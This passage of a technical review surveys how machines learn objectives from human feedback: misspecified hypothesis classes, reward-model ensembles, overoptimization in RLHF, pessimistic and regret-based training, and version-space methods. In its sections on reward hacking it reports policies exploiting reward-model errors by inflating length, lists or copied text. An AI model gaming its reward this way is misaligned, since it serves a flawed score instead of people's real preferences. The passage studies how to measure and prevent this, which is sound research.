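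A method that returns a point estimate doesn't give even this warning, because some candidate always fits best. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. The policies that the model can represent correspond to a limited class of reward functions. If the true reward function lies outside this class, DPO picks the closest one inside it, and which one is closest depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. The result can reverse some preferences and lower the average reward, even with unlimited error-free data.

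### Looking for signs of a missing objective

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) looked for an earlier warning in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates the objective together with β, a measure of how reliably a person picks the better option. If a candidate objective explains a demonstration well, the person looks reliable under that candidate. If the person looks almost random under every candidate, they may care about something the robot has no feature for.

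Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot's candidate objectives put different weights on efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and high reliability from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no candidate took into account, the robot spread probability almost evenly over the candidates and assigned the most probability to the lowest reliability level. This low reliability correctly indicated that the true objective was not among the candidates.

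Then the researchers changed where the person started. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The robot could also raise a false alarm, judging a single demonstration unreliable even though the right objective was among the candidates. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature favoured lowering it immediately. All twelve demonstrations together still pointed to the right weights.

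The second version of the method deals with corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it moves. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from it. In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot's understanding of the task significantly higher, which makes sense because learning less from a push doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

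### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot can also rule out the true objective when it is among the candidates and the person makes no mistakes, if the robot is wrong about how people turn objectives into choices. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, simulated a person who chooses between lotteries and distorts their probabilities, as people do in many experiments. Every answer was faithful to that person's preferences. They then built the set of functions that fit the answers, on the false assumption that the person takes probabilities at face value. After 40 questions the true function was outside the set, and after 50 the set still contained other functions, so there was no warning of the error. The error made the method overestimate a financial risk, which is the cautious direction, but nothing guarantees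 that such errors will be cautious.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator a method can tolerate when it learns from unlimited demonstrations. A method that assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally, as an exact version space does, can tolerate none. The usual noisy model, in which people are exponentially more likely to take better actions, is much more robust. It still leads to the right optimal behaviour if people take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

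If only β is wrong, the noisy model still ranks all policies correctly, because a wrong β just rescales the reward function, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. But the wrong scale does affect rules that compare values across candidate objectives.

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to one.

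The gate and door example shows how this can happen. Start with rewards of 1 for staying at the gate, 3 for staying at the door and 0 for moving. Then add shaping for a discount factor of 0.5, with a potential of 0 at the gate and 1,000 at the door. The rewards become 1 for staying at the gate, 500 for going to the door, −497 for staying there and −1,000 for going back. The returns from the gate are:

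| Discount factor | Stay at the gate | Go to the door and stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 2.04 | −17.3 |

Suppose these are the owner's true rewards and the owner's discount factor is 0.51. The owner stays at the gate. A robot that assumes 0.5 calculates that someone with these rewards would go to the door, so it deletes the true objective.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for the discount factor and for beliefs about how the environment works. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the mistake in either assumption, the learned and true reward functions can be 0.5 apart. This is a worst case, and the example above needs huge rewards that almost cancel out. A narrower hypothesis class might exclude such cases, but the designer would have to be sure that it didn't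 also exclude the true objective.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from faulty feedback in simulated tasks. Its method keeps a probability distribution over rewards and learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. The experiments made one kind of feedback differ from the learner's model of it, for example by adding more noise than the learner assumed. On two grid tasks, learners that used only the faulty kind kept between 10% and 79% of their normal performance. Learners that used all four kinds kept at least 90% when the fault was in the comparisons, ratings or stops. They kept only 38% and 50% when it was in the demonstrations, even though each task had only one demonstration among 385 pieces of feedback. Mixing several kinds of feedback therefore helps, but it gives much less protection when the most influential kind is faulty.

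### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for a missing objective is to enlarge the hypothesis class, but a larger class takes more questions to narrow down. If each feature has five possible weights, singling out one objective takes at least 24 yes-or-no answers with ten features and at least 47 with twenty. Under the unanimity rule, each extra candidate can also block actions, so the robot holds back more often until those candidates are ruled out.

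Adding features only when the person needs them may take less effort. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people teach a new feature by changing the scene as well as by moving the robot, because they can't express some preferences about objects by moving the arm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to revise the features, and demonstrations to learn how much each one matters.

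Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person wrote and add a learned correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

With the right correction g, the corrected reward function can equal any reward function, so the written one no longer limits what the machine can learn. To reduce the number of questions, the method discourages corrections to trajectories that the written function already ranks as the person does. Where the two disagree, it favors lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory. In tests where agents tend to exploit flawed rewards, it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learned a reward function from scratch. However, it returns a single g, so it doesn't show which other corrections would have fit the comparisons.

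A catch-all hypothesis stands for everything the class leaves out. Bobu and colleagues do something similar when they estimate the probability that no known feature explains a push. The delivery robot could add a fifth candidate, "none of these", which gives every answer a probability of ½. Suppose all five start with equal weights and the robot again assumes 10% of answers are wrong. The owner who minds the flower bed and wants hot food truthfully answers that they prefer the completed past trip to the abandoned one, Slow to Fast, and Wait to Slow. After these three answers, the catch-all has 41% of the weight, ahead of r2 and r3 with 27% each.

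If r3 were true instead, the owner's answers to the same three questions would give r3 a probability of 77% and the catch-all 13%. A robot that held back whenever the catch-all had more than 10% would need another answer before it could act, even though r3 was true. The catch-all also assigns no values to actions, so the robot can't calculate regret under it and can only take a default action or ask for help.

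A better model of human error can reduce the number of questions a system needs to ask if it shows where the errors are. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from human answers, their model of how people judge clips led to behaviour that matched people's interests better than a model based on summed reward did. Inattention is a common problem in demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may focus on the laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone can't distinguish a feature the person neglected from one they don't care about.

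Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot estimate which features the person neglected, discard its conclusions about those features, and ask comparison questions about them. In simulations with a robot arm, this produced 13.0% more reward than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The standard method used its early questions to undo false conclusions. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to watch improved the results further. But when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded correct information and started at a disadvantage. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses the ideal case, in which an oracle flags every situation where the feedback is biased and the machine can concentrate its questions there. Real systems have to estimate those flags and can get them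 wrong.

A machine can't simply learn people's errors and objectives together from the same answers. Someone who always picks the best option under r4 gives the same answers as someone who always picks the worst option under r4 with every value reversed. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. Some evidence about errors has to come from cases where the objective is already known. Bobu and colleagues collected such evidence by telling people what to correct and recording how they pushed the arm.

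## What do ensembles of neural reward models do instead?

Developers of language models usually represent an objective as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Such a reward model can have billions of weights. Many settings of those weights fit any given set of comparisons, and neither a short list nor a few inequalities can describe them all. To judge how far to trust a score, researchers therefore tend to train several reward models on similar data and use the differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring this uncertainty, describes such ensembles as the predominant approach.

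### Building and combining an ensemble

To build a reward model, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it on people's comparisons. Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed changes the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the data, which produces a slightly different network. Some researchers also give each member of the ensemble its own random resample of the comparisons.

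Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn the members' scores R₁, …, Rₖ into one reward:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- the minimum, which applies maximin to one response at a time
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

We can treat the delivery robot's candidates r1, r2 and r3 as an ensemble of three. Each rule then chooses a different action:

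| Rule | Fast | Slow | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0 | Fast |
| Minimum | −6 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | −1.29 | 1.78 | 0 | Slow |

The variance penalty can reject an option that every member prefers, because it also penalizes disagreement about how good an option is. Suppose four members score an option 1 and a fifth scores it 11. The mean is 3 and the variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the option gets −5. An option that all five members score 0 would beat it, even though every member scores that option lower. The mean and the minimum always rank one option above another when every member does.

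Taking the minimum can also fail, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores. Each network can therefore add its own constant to its scores for all responses to a prompt. As with the constants added to r3, a member with a high constant would never supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

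### Overoptimization with and without an ensemble

A policy trained against a single reward model often improves for a while and then gets worse even as its score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Measuring this requires a true score for every response, which is more than people can supply, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers reversed 25% of its answers, because human annotators disagree at about that rate, and then trained five much smaller reward models on the resulting labels, changing only the random seed.

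They optimised against these models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), training changes the language model itself in small steps. Developers usually combine PPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

reward for response y = R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

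Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the original one and x is the prompt. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. In this formula and the ones below, β is the weight on a KL divergence, not how reliably a person answers.

With best-of-n, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance completely prevented overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Taking the mean did not prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a typical single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

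PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited the policy's real improvement.

The members' disagreement during PPO suggests why the variance penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5 times when PPO optimized only their mean reward, but only about 20% with the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated. The benefits persisted with reward models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and four members did about as well as five.

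These results were encouraging for a method that takes little compute, but the test was favourable. The label errors were random, whereas people's errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers. The researchers also relied solely on a neural network to judge which responses were good.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Imagine an adversary who wants to lower a response's average score by giving more weight to the members that dislike it. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The lowest total of average score and payment is the effective reward:

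effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the plain average over the members' scores r. To reach this minimum, the adversary weights each member in proportion to exp(−r/β).

If β is very large, the penalty for moving any weight is so high that the effective reward is the mean. The penalty disappears as β approaches 0, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

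When an ensemble has few members, their scores may look nothing like a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten members give a response 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, and the sample variance is 2.84.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |
| Close to 0 | −2.00 | Falls without limit |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring members from 20% to 93%, and the shortcut is slightly too optimistic. At β = 0.25, the shortcut is far too pessimistic, because its value of −4.49 is lower than any member's score. Its value falls below every member's score whenever β is less than about 0.44.

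Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula also depends on finer details of the distribution that can't be estimated reliably from a few scores. They note that with five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. That error seems an equally good reason to distrust the shortcut, which multiplies the variance by 1/(2β).

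Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, so that λ needs no separate tuning. But the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would then imply λ = 50, whereas they used λ = 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. With λ = 50, the response above would get about −141. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's β to be a multiple of the training β, which avoids such extremes, but then the multiple has to be tuned. They give a derivation but don't report training a policy with it.

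Uncertainty about rewards does not by itself imply pessimism either. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which gives the response a score of 1.78 at β = 1, higher than the mean. The case for the pessimistic version is that training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Combining the scores can't correct a mistake that every member makes. If all ten members give a response a score of 2, the mean, the minimum and the formula at any β all give 2.

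### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such mistakes. They suspected that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would share many of its tendencies, so they also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with a different seed, at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

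The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were much more likely to overrate the same responses.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared best-of-n summaries with summaries from the original policy. The best-of-n summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected it, 87.3% when the selection used the average score of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when it used the average of five with different pretraining. Using the minimum score generally worked worse than the other ways of combining scores. During reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles that varied the pretraining.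 Evaluation by a separate language model that had no access to the preference data showed more overoptimization than evaluation by the larger reward model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can share their errors.

Even the more varied ensembles had faults in common:

- In a test of helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its members trained on separately. In the data, people's preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often.
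- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original. People had only a slight preference for longer summaries.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less is less likely to be wrong.

These results are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. I also find them more informative about real use, because the reward models for two of the three tasks learned from comparisons made by people.

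Adding members would not help, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. Averaging n members shrinks the individual errors in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the individual errors have a typical size of 2 and the shared error is 1, five members reduce the individual part to about 0.9 and a hundred reduce it to 0.2, while the shared part stays at 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for the trained policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the part of the score that all members share, including any shared error.

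Training magnifies any error the ensemble's members share. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r/β). If the reward model overrates a response by 1, that response becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to correctly scored ones. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A fairly small shared error can therefore dominate the policy's behaviour when the KL penalty is weak.

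Shared errors also make disagreement between ensemble members a poor guide to which comparisons to ask people about. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose these comparisons. This worked no better than choosing at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's error, and they thought this was partly because all the members came from one language model.

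### Why an ensemble is not a version space

Unlike a version space, an ensemble contains only a few objectives that one training procedure happened to find. The objectives it leaves out can matter a lot. In the polytope example, after the owner compared two trips along the paved path, the weight on minutes saved, w₁, could be anything from 0 to 1, and the weight on crossing a flower bed, w₂, anything from −1 to 1. A trip that saves one minute and crosses one bed is worth w₁ + w₂, which could be anywhere from −1 to 2.

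Suppose we train five linear reward models on the same answer, gradually adjusting their weights to fit it. Neither trip crossed a flower bed, so training leaves each model's w₂ at its small random starting value. If all five end with w₁ = 1 and w₂ between −0.05 and 0.05, they score the new trip between 0.95 and 1.05. The models agree closely even though the answer gives no evidence about flower beds. Taking the minimum still gives 0.95, although the owner's true value could be −1.

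Neural networks have no separate weight for flower beds, and pretraining influences how they score outcomes that the comparisons didn't cover. This may make the scores they agree on more reasonable, or it may only make their scores more similar. Either way, the true objective may not be one of the ensemble's members, and its scores may fall outside the range of theirs, so the unanimity rule's guarantee doesn't carry over to an ensemble.

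An ensemble can also learn from feedback that contains errors, because its members don't have to fit every answer. A false answer shifts their weights but doesn't permanently rule out any reward function. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the reward models correctly predicted only 60–75% of the held-out validation comparisons. An exact version space would probably have been empty after so many contradictory labels, unless its hypothesis class was rich enough to fit the errors too.

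### Uncertainty from a single network

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. If so, measuring the distance from the training data directly makes sense. It also takes less memory than running several large reward models throughout training.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with the reward model's last layer. Just before producing a score, the network represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers e, called an embedding. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The uncertainty is

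U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the embeddings in the training data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small positive constant, and b depends on the data and the confidence required.

For example, suppose the embedding lists the minutes saved and the flower beds crossed, and b = c = 1. If the training data contain 99 trips that each saved one minute and crossed no beds, M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another such trip has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. A trip that also crosses one bed has an uncertainty of √(1/100 + 1), or about 1.0. The method therefore detects the gap that all five linear models missed, but only if the embedding registers flower beds. The supporting theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network.

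In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model, this measure rose as the reward model's scores drifted from those of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the drift less well, especially on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this.

The researchers then used the measure to define a set of last-layer weights around the fitted ones. Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy for the worst weights in this set, scoring its responses relative to some acceptable reference responses. The same worst weights must apply to every response, whereas an ensemble's minimum may use a different member for each one. Switching members exaggerates the danger, just as choosing a new worst candidate for each of the robot's trips does. Zhang and colleagues prove that their approach is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

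GPT-4 and human annotators compared the resulting policies:

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-weight models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| Ensemble of small add-ons to one model | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from good reference responses, since it also beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%. Ordinary PPO with the references lost to AdvPO by a smaller margin, 55% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues left models of around 70 billion weights to future work.

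*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a similar penalty, which grows as a response's internal representation moves away from those of the original policy's responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one reward model to output a range of scores. It calibrates the range so that it should contain the right score at a chosen rate, then uses the range during reinforcement learning. Such guarantees normally require new responses to resemble the calibration data, but training against a reward model tends to produce responses that differ from it.

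Measures of uncertainty can address different problems. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that predict a variance along with each score to capture how noisy people's answers are. Other methods use the gap between two responses' scores to estimate how certain a person's preference is, without modelling uncertainty about the reward itself. Both measures could indicate low uncertainty about a flower bed that the reward model had never encountered.

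### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds the pessimism into the reward model. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. It repeatedly uses the current model to pick the best of several responses, then adjusts the model to lower the scores of those picks relative to reference responses. A second term in the training objective keeps the model consistent with people's comparisons. PET therefore aims for the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the feedback well.

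This method resembles a version space more than an ensemble does, because it searches for a plausible objective under which the policy does badly, but it keeps only the one it finds. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the adjusted model beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary model. A policy trained using PPO with no KL penalty also performed well, despite moving far from the original. Xu and colleagues prove that their best-of-n policy does about as well as one based on any other reward model, provided the data cover what that other policy would do. The proof doesn't extend to better policies that the data don't cover.

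Pessimism about value can go too far, for the same reasons that maximin can. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimises the largest regret across all distributions over reward functions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned one. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For a single prompt, considering all these distributions reduces to letting an adversary change the responses' scores by a total of at most δ.

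Suppose two responses have learned scores of 3 and 2, and δ = 2. A policy that maximises its worst-case value splits its probability equally between them. In the worst case, the adversary lowers one response's score by 2, which lowers the policy's expected value by 1. A policy that minimises its largest regret chooses the better-scoring response 75% of the time. If the adversary raises the first score to 5, the best possible value is 5 and the policy gets 4.25. If the adversary raises the second score to 4, the best possible value is 4 and the policy gets 3.25. The regret is 0.75 both times, and no other split guarantees a smaller one. This policy hedges but still uses the learned ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the ranking is correct, the regret-minimising policy's true value is at least as high as the worst-case policy's.

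To apply this to a language model, they add a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. They build on GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The experiments used a policy with 0.5 billion weights and a separate reward model as the gold standard, and measured improvement over the original policy.

| Method | Highest gold score reached |
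|---|---|
| Regret, with a smoothed bonus and a δ that grows with drift | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the whole bonus on one sampled response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, which conflicts with what Coste and colleagues found. This may be partly because each figure is a method's peak gold score, which ignores any later collapse. In practice, nobody has a gold score to show when to stop training. The training also lacked the KL penalty that the earlier ensembles needed to perform at their best with PPO. The regret method's lead depends on its refinements, since the simpler version scored below GRPO and PPO.

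*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) handles disagreement among reward functions by varying the policy's answers. Its method, ROSA, samples several responses to a prompt, takes the best score among them under each reward function, and averages these best scores. The policy therefore scores higher when its samples include at least one good response for every plausible objective.

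ROSA was tested by training Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, on mathematics problems marked by eight automatic judges. Six, three or one of the judges had the right answer, depending on the run, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA withstood the bad judges better than ordinary training, the ensemble minimum or the mean minus one standard deviation. The last two, which are pessimistic, struggled because they can score a right answer no higher than a wrong one. If six judges accept the right answer and two reject it, the minimum is 0, the same as for an answer that all eight reject. If only three accept it, the mean minus one standard deviation is about −0.11, which is lower than the 0 for an answer that all eight reject.

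Variety works well for mathematics, where a learner can produce several answers and someone can check them. It offers less protection when each response has its own consequences. For example, if the delivery robot chooses randomly between Fast and Slow, it might still drive through the flower bed.

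## Can the full set be kept when the objective is a neural network?

A machine can check whether a network belongs to the version space by running it on every comparison the person has answered. Checking whether all the networks that pass agree about a choice is much harder. In Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting (HSBC), Xie and colleagues keep the answers, search for 16 networks that fit them, and use these networks to represent the rest. They compared the method with an ordinary ensemble on simulated robots.

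### Cuts with curved edges

Each network θ gives a trajectory τ a total reward J(τ; θ). If the person prefers A to B, the network agrees with the answer when

f(θ) = J(A; θ) − J(B; θ) ≥ 0

This is the same cut as for linear rewards, but its edge is curved instead of flat, because a network multiplies weights together.

The problem appears even in a network with two weights. Suppose it scores a trip by multiplying the number of flower beds avoided by w₁ and then by w₂. If the owner prefers avoiding more beds, the networks that fit this preference have w₁w₂ ≥ 0, so their weights have the same sign or at least one is zero. The weights (1, 3) and (−3, −1) both meet this condition, but their midpoint, (−1, 1), does not. Linear programming relies on every point between two members of the set also being a member, so it can no longer find the extreme values. Xie and colleagues used networks with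 three hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 134,000 weights in the simplest task.

### Counting votes

HSBC collects answers in batches of N and gives each network one vote for every answer it agrees with. An exact cut keeps only networks with all N votes, so a single false answer removes the true objective. An error-tolerant cut keeps a network if

votes ≥ (1 − γ)N, rounded down

where γ is the largest share of answers in a batch that might be false. With N = 10 and γ = 30%, a network needs seven votes. If at most three answers are false, the true objective agrees with at least seven and stays in the set. The same argument applies to every later batch, and nobody has to work out which answers were false.

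Suppose r4 is the true objective among the delivery robot's four candidates, and the owner answers the same three questions twice. They misclick on the question about the two past trips the first time, but answer all three questions correctly the second time.

| Candidate | Votes in batch 1 (one slip) | Votes in batch 2 (no slips) |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 1 |
| r2 | 2 | 1 |
| r3 | 2 | 1 |
| r4 | 2 | 3 |

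An exact cut would remove every candidate after the first batch. With γ = 1/3, a candidate needs two votes, so all four survive the first batch and only r4 survives the second. The tolerance keeps the true objective in the set, but the first three answers ruled out no candidates.

The guarantee depends on the share of false answers staying within the limit γ in every batch. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten contains more than two false answers 32% of the time. Setting γ to 20% would then almost certainly remove the true objective within a few dozen batches. Keeping it through 120 batches with about 90% probability would require a γ of 60%. A network would then need to match only four of the ten answers in each batch, and one that guessed at random would pass a batch 83% of the time.

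Larger batches help because the share of errors varies less. With the same 1,200 answers in twelve batches of 100, a γ of 30% would keep the true objective about 93% of the time. But the machine would update its set only twelve times, so it would have fewer chances to improve its questions.

Votes don't carry over between batches either. With γ = 30% and ten batches of ten answers, a network that disagrees with three answers in every batch is kept despite 30 disagreements, while one that disagrees with four answers in a single batch and none elsewhere is removed. A person who gets tired and makes several mistakes in a row could therefore do more harm than one who makes more mistakes spread evenly.

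The guarantee also covers only the true objective, so wrong objectives can remain in the set. Suppose a network ranks six of ten pairs differently from the true objective, and the person answers three of those six falsely. The network agrees with the three false answers and with four true ones, so it stays in the set with seven votes.

### Finding networks that fit

To find networks that pass the cuts, HSBC starts from several random networks and adjusts their weights step by step. This needs a gradient, which shows how a small change in the weights would affect the result. Votes don't provide one, because a vote is 0 or 1 and a small change usually leaves it the same. HSBC therefore replaces each vote with a sigmoid σ, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

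pass ≈ σ( Σ σ(f(θ)) − ν(1 − γ)N )

The sum runs over the answers in a batch, ν adjusts the threshold, and the two curves have separate steepness settings. The search maximises the product of these values over all batches so far. After each new batch, it resumes from the networks it found last time.

The smooth count can differ from the real one. Suppose a batch has three answers, a network needs two votes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A network that ranks all three pairs correctly by a margin of 0.1 gets three real votes but a smooth count of only 1.57. A network that ranks one pair correctly by 5 and two wrongly by 0.1 gets a smooth count of 1.94, so the search would favour it even though it has only one real vote.

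HSBC therefore uses real votes to filter out the networks that fail. It then copies some of the survivors, adding a little random noise to each copy's weights, until there are 16 networks again. If only four pass, the other twelve are near copies and provide little information about the rest of the version space. A copy may also violate a cut, because the noise is added after filtering.

Once the networks satisfy the cuts, nothing in the search pushes them apart. The five linear models trained without flower beds kept their starting weights for flower beds, and networks found by the search can likewise keep their starting behavior on things missing from the feedback. Starting from very different networks helps, but the 16 are still not a random sample of the version space. If the search finds no network that satisfies the cuts, the version space may still contain one, so the machine loses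 a clear warning that something is wrong.

### Choosing the comparisons

The robot plans using the average score of the 16 networks. It simulates between 256 and 1,024 short sequences of actions, favours those with the best average scores, acts, and plans again. HSBC cuts the resulting trajectories into segments and pairs segments from a new trajectory with segments from stored ones. For each pair, it calculates

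disagreement = 4 × n₊ × n₋ / 16²

where n₊ networks prefer the first segment and n₋ don't. The score is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. In most of the tests, the method asked the simulated person about a pair only if its score was above 0.75. A split of 4 to 12 scores exactly 0.75 and fails, so at least five networks had to dissent.

This rule favours questions that remove many networks, but it can miss comparisons on which only a few networks disagree with the rest. Suppose 10% of the candidates in the version space disagree with the rest on a comparison. Even if the 16 networks were independent random draws from that space, they would include at least five of those candidates less than 2% of the time, and all 16 would agree about 19% of the time.

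Agreement among 16 networks is weak evidence that the whole set agrees. If the networks are drawn independently, it gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of candidates disagree with them. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 networks, all in agreement. Khani and colleagues needed only two samples to check for agreement because their problem had a linear structure, which these networks lack.

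### How many answers are enough?

Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the number of answers K that an exact version of the method needs when every answer is correct:

K = O( ζ (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) log(1/ε) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network left in the version space ranks at most a fraction ε of comparisons differently from the person. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

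The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the hypothesis class is. It is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers is matched by some candidate in the class. The disagreement coefficient, ζ, measures how widely nearly correct candidates disagree. For each ρ, some candidates differ from the truth on at most a share ρ of comparisons. ζ is the largest ratio, over all ρ, of the share of comparisons on which at least two of these candidates disagree to ρ.

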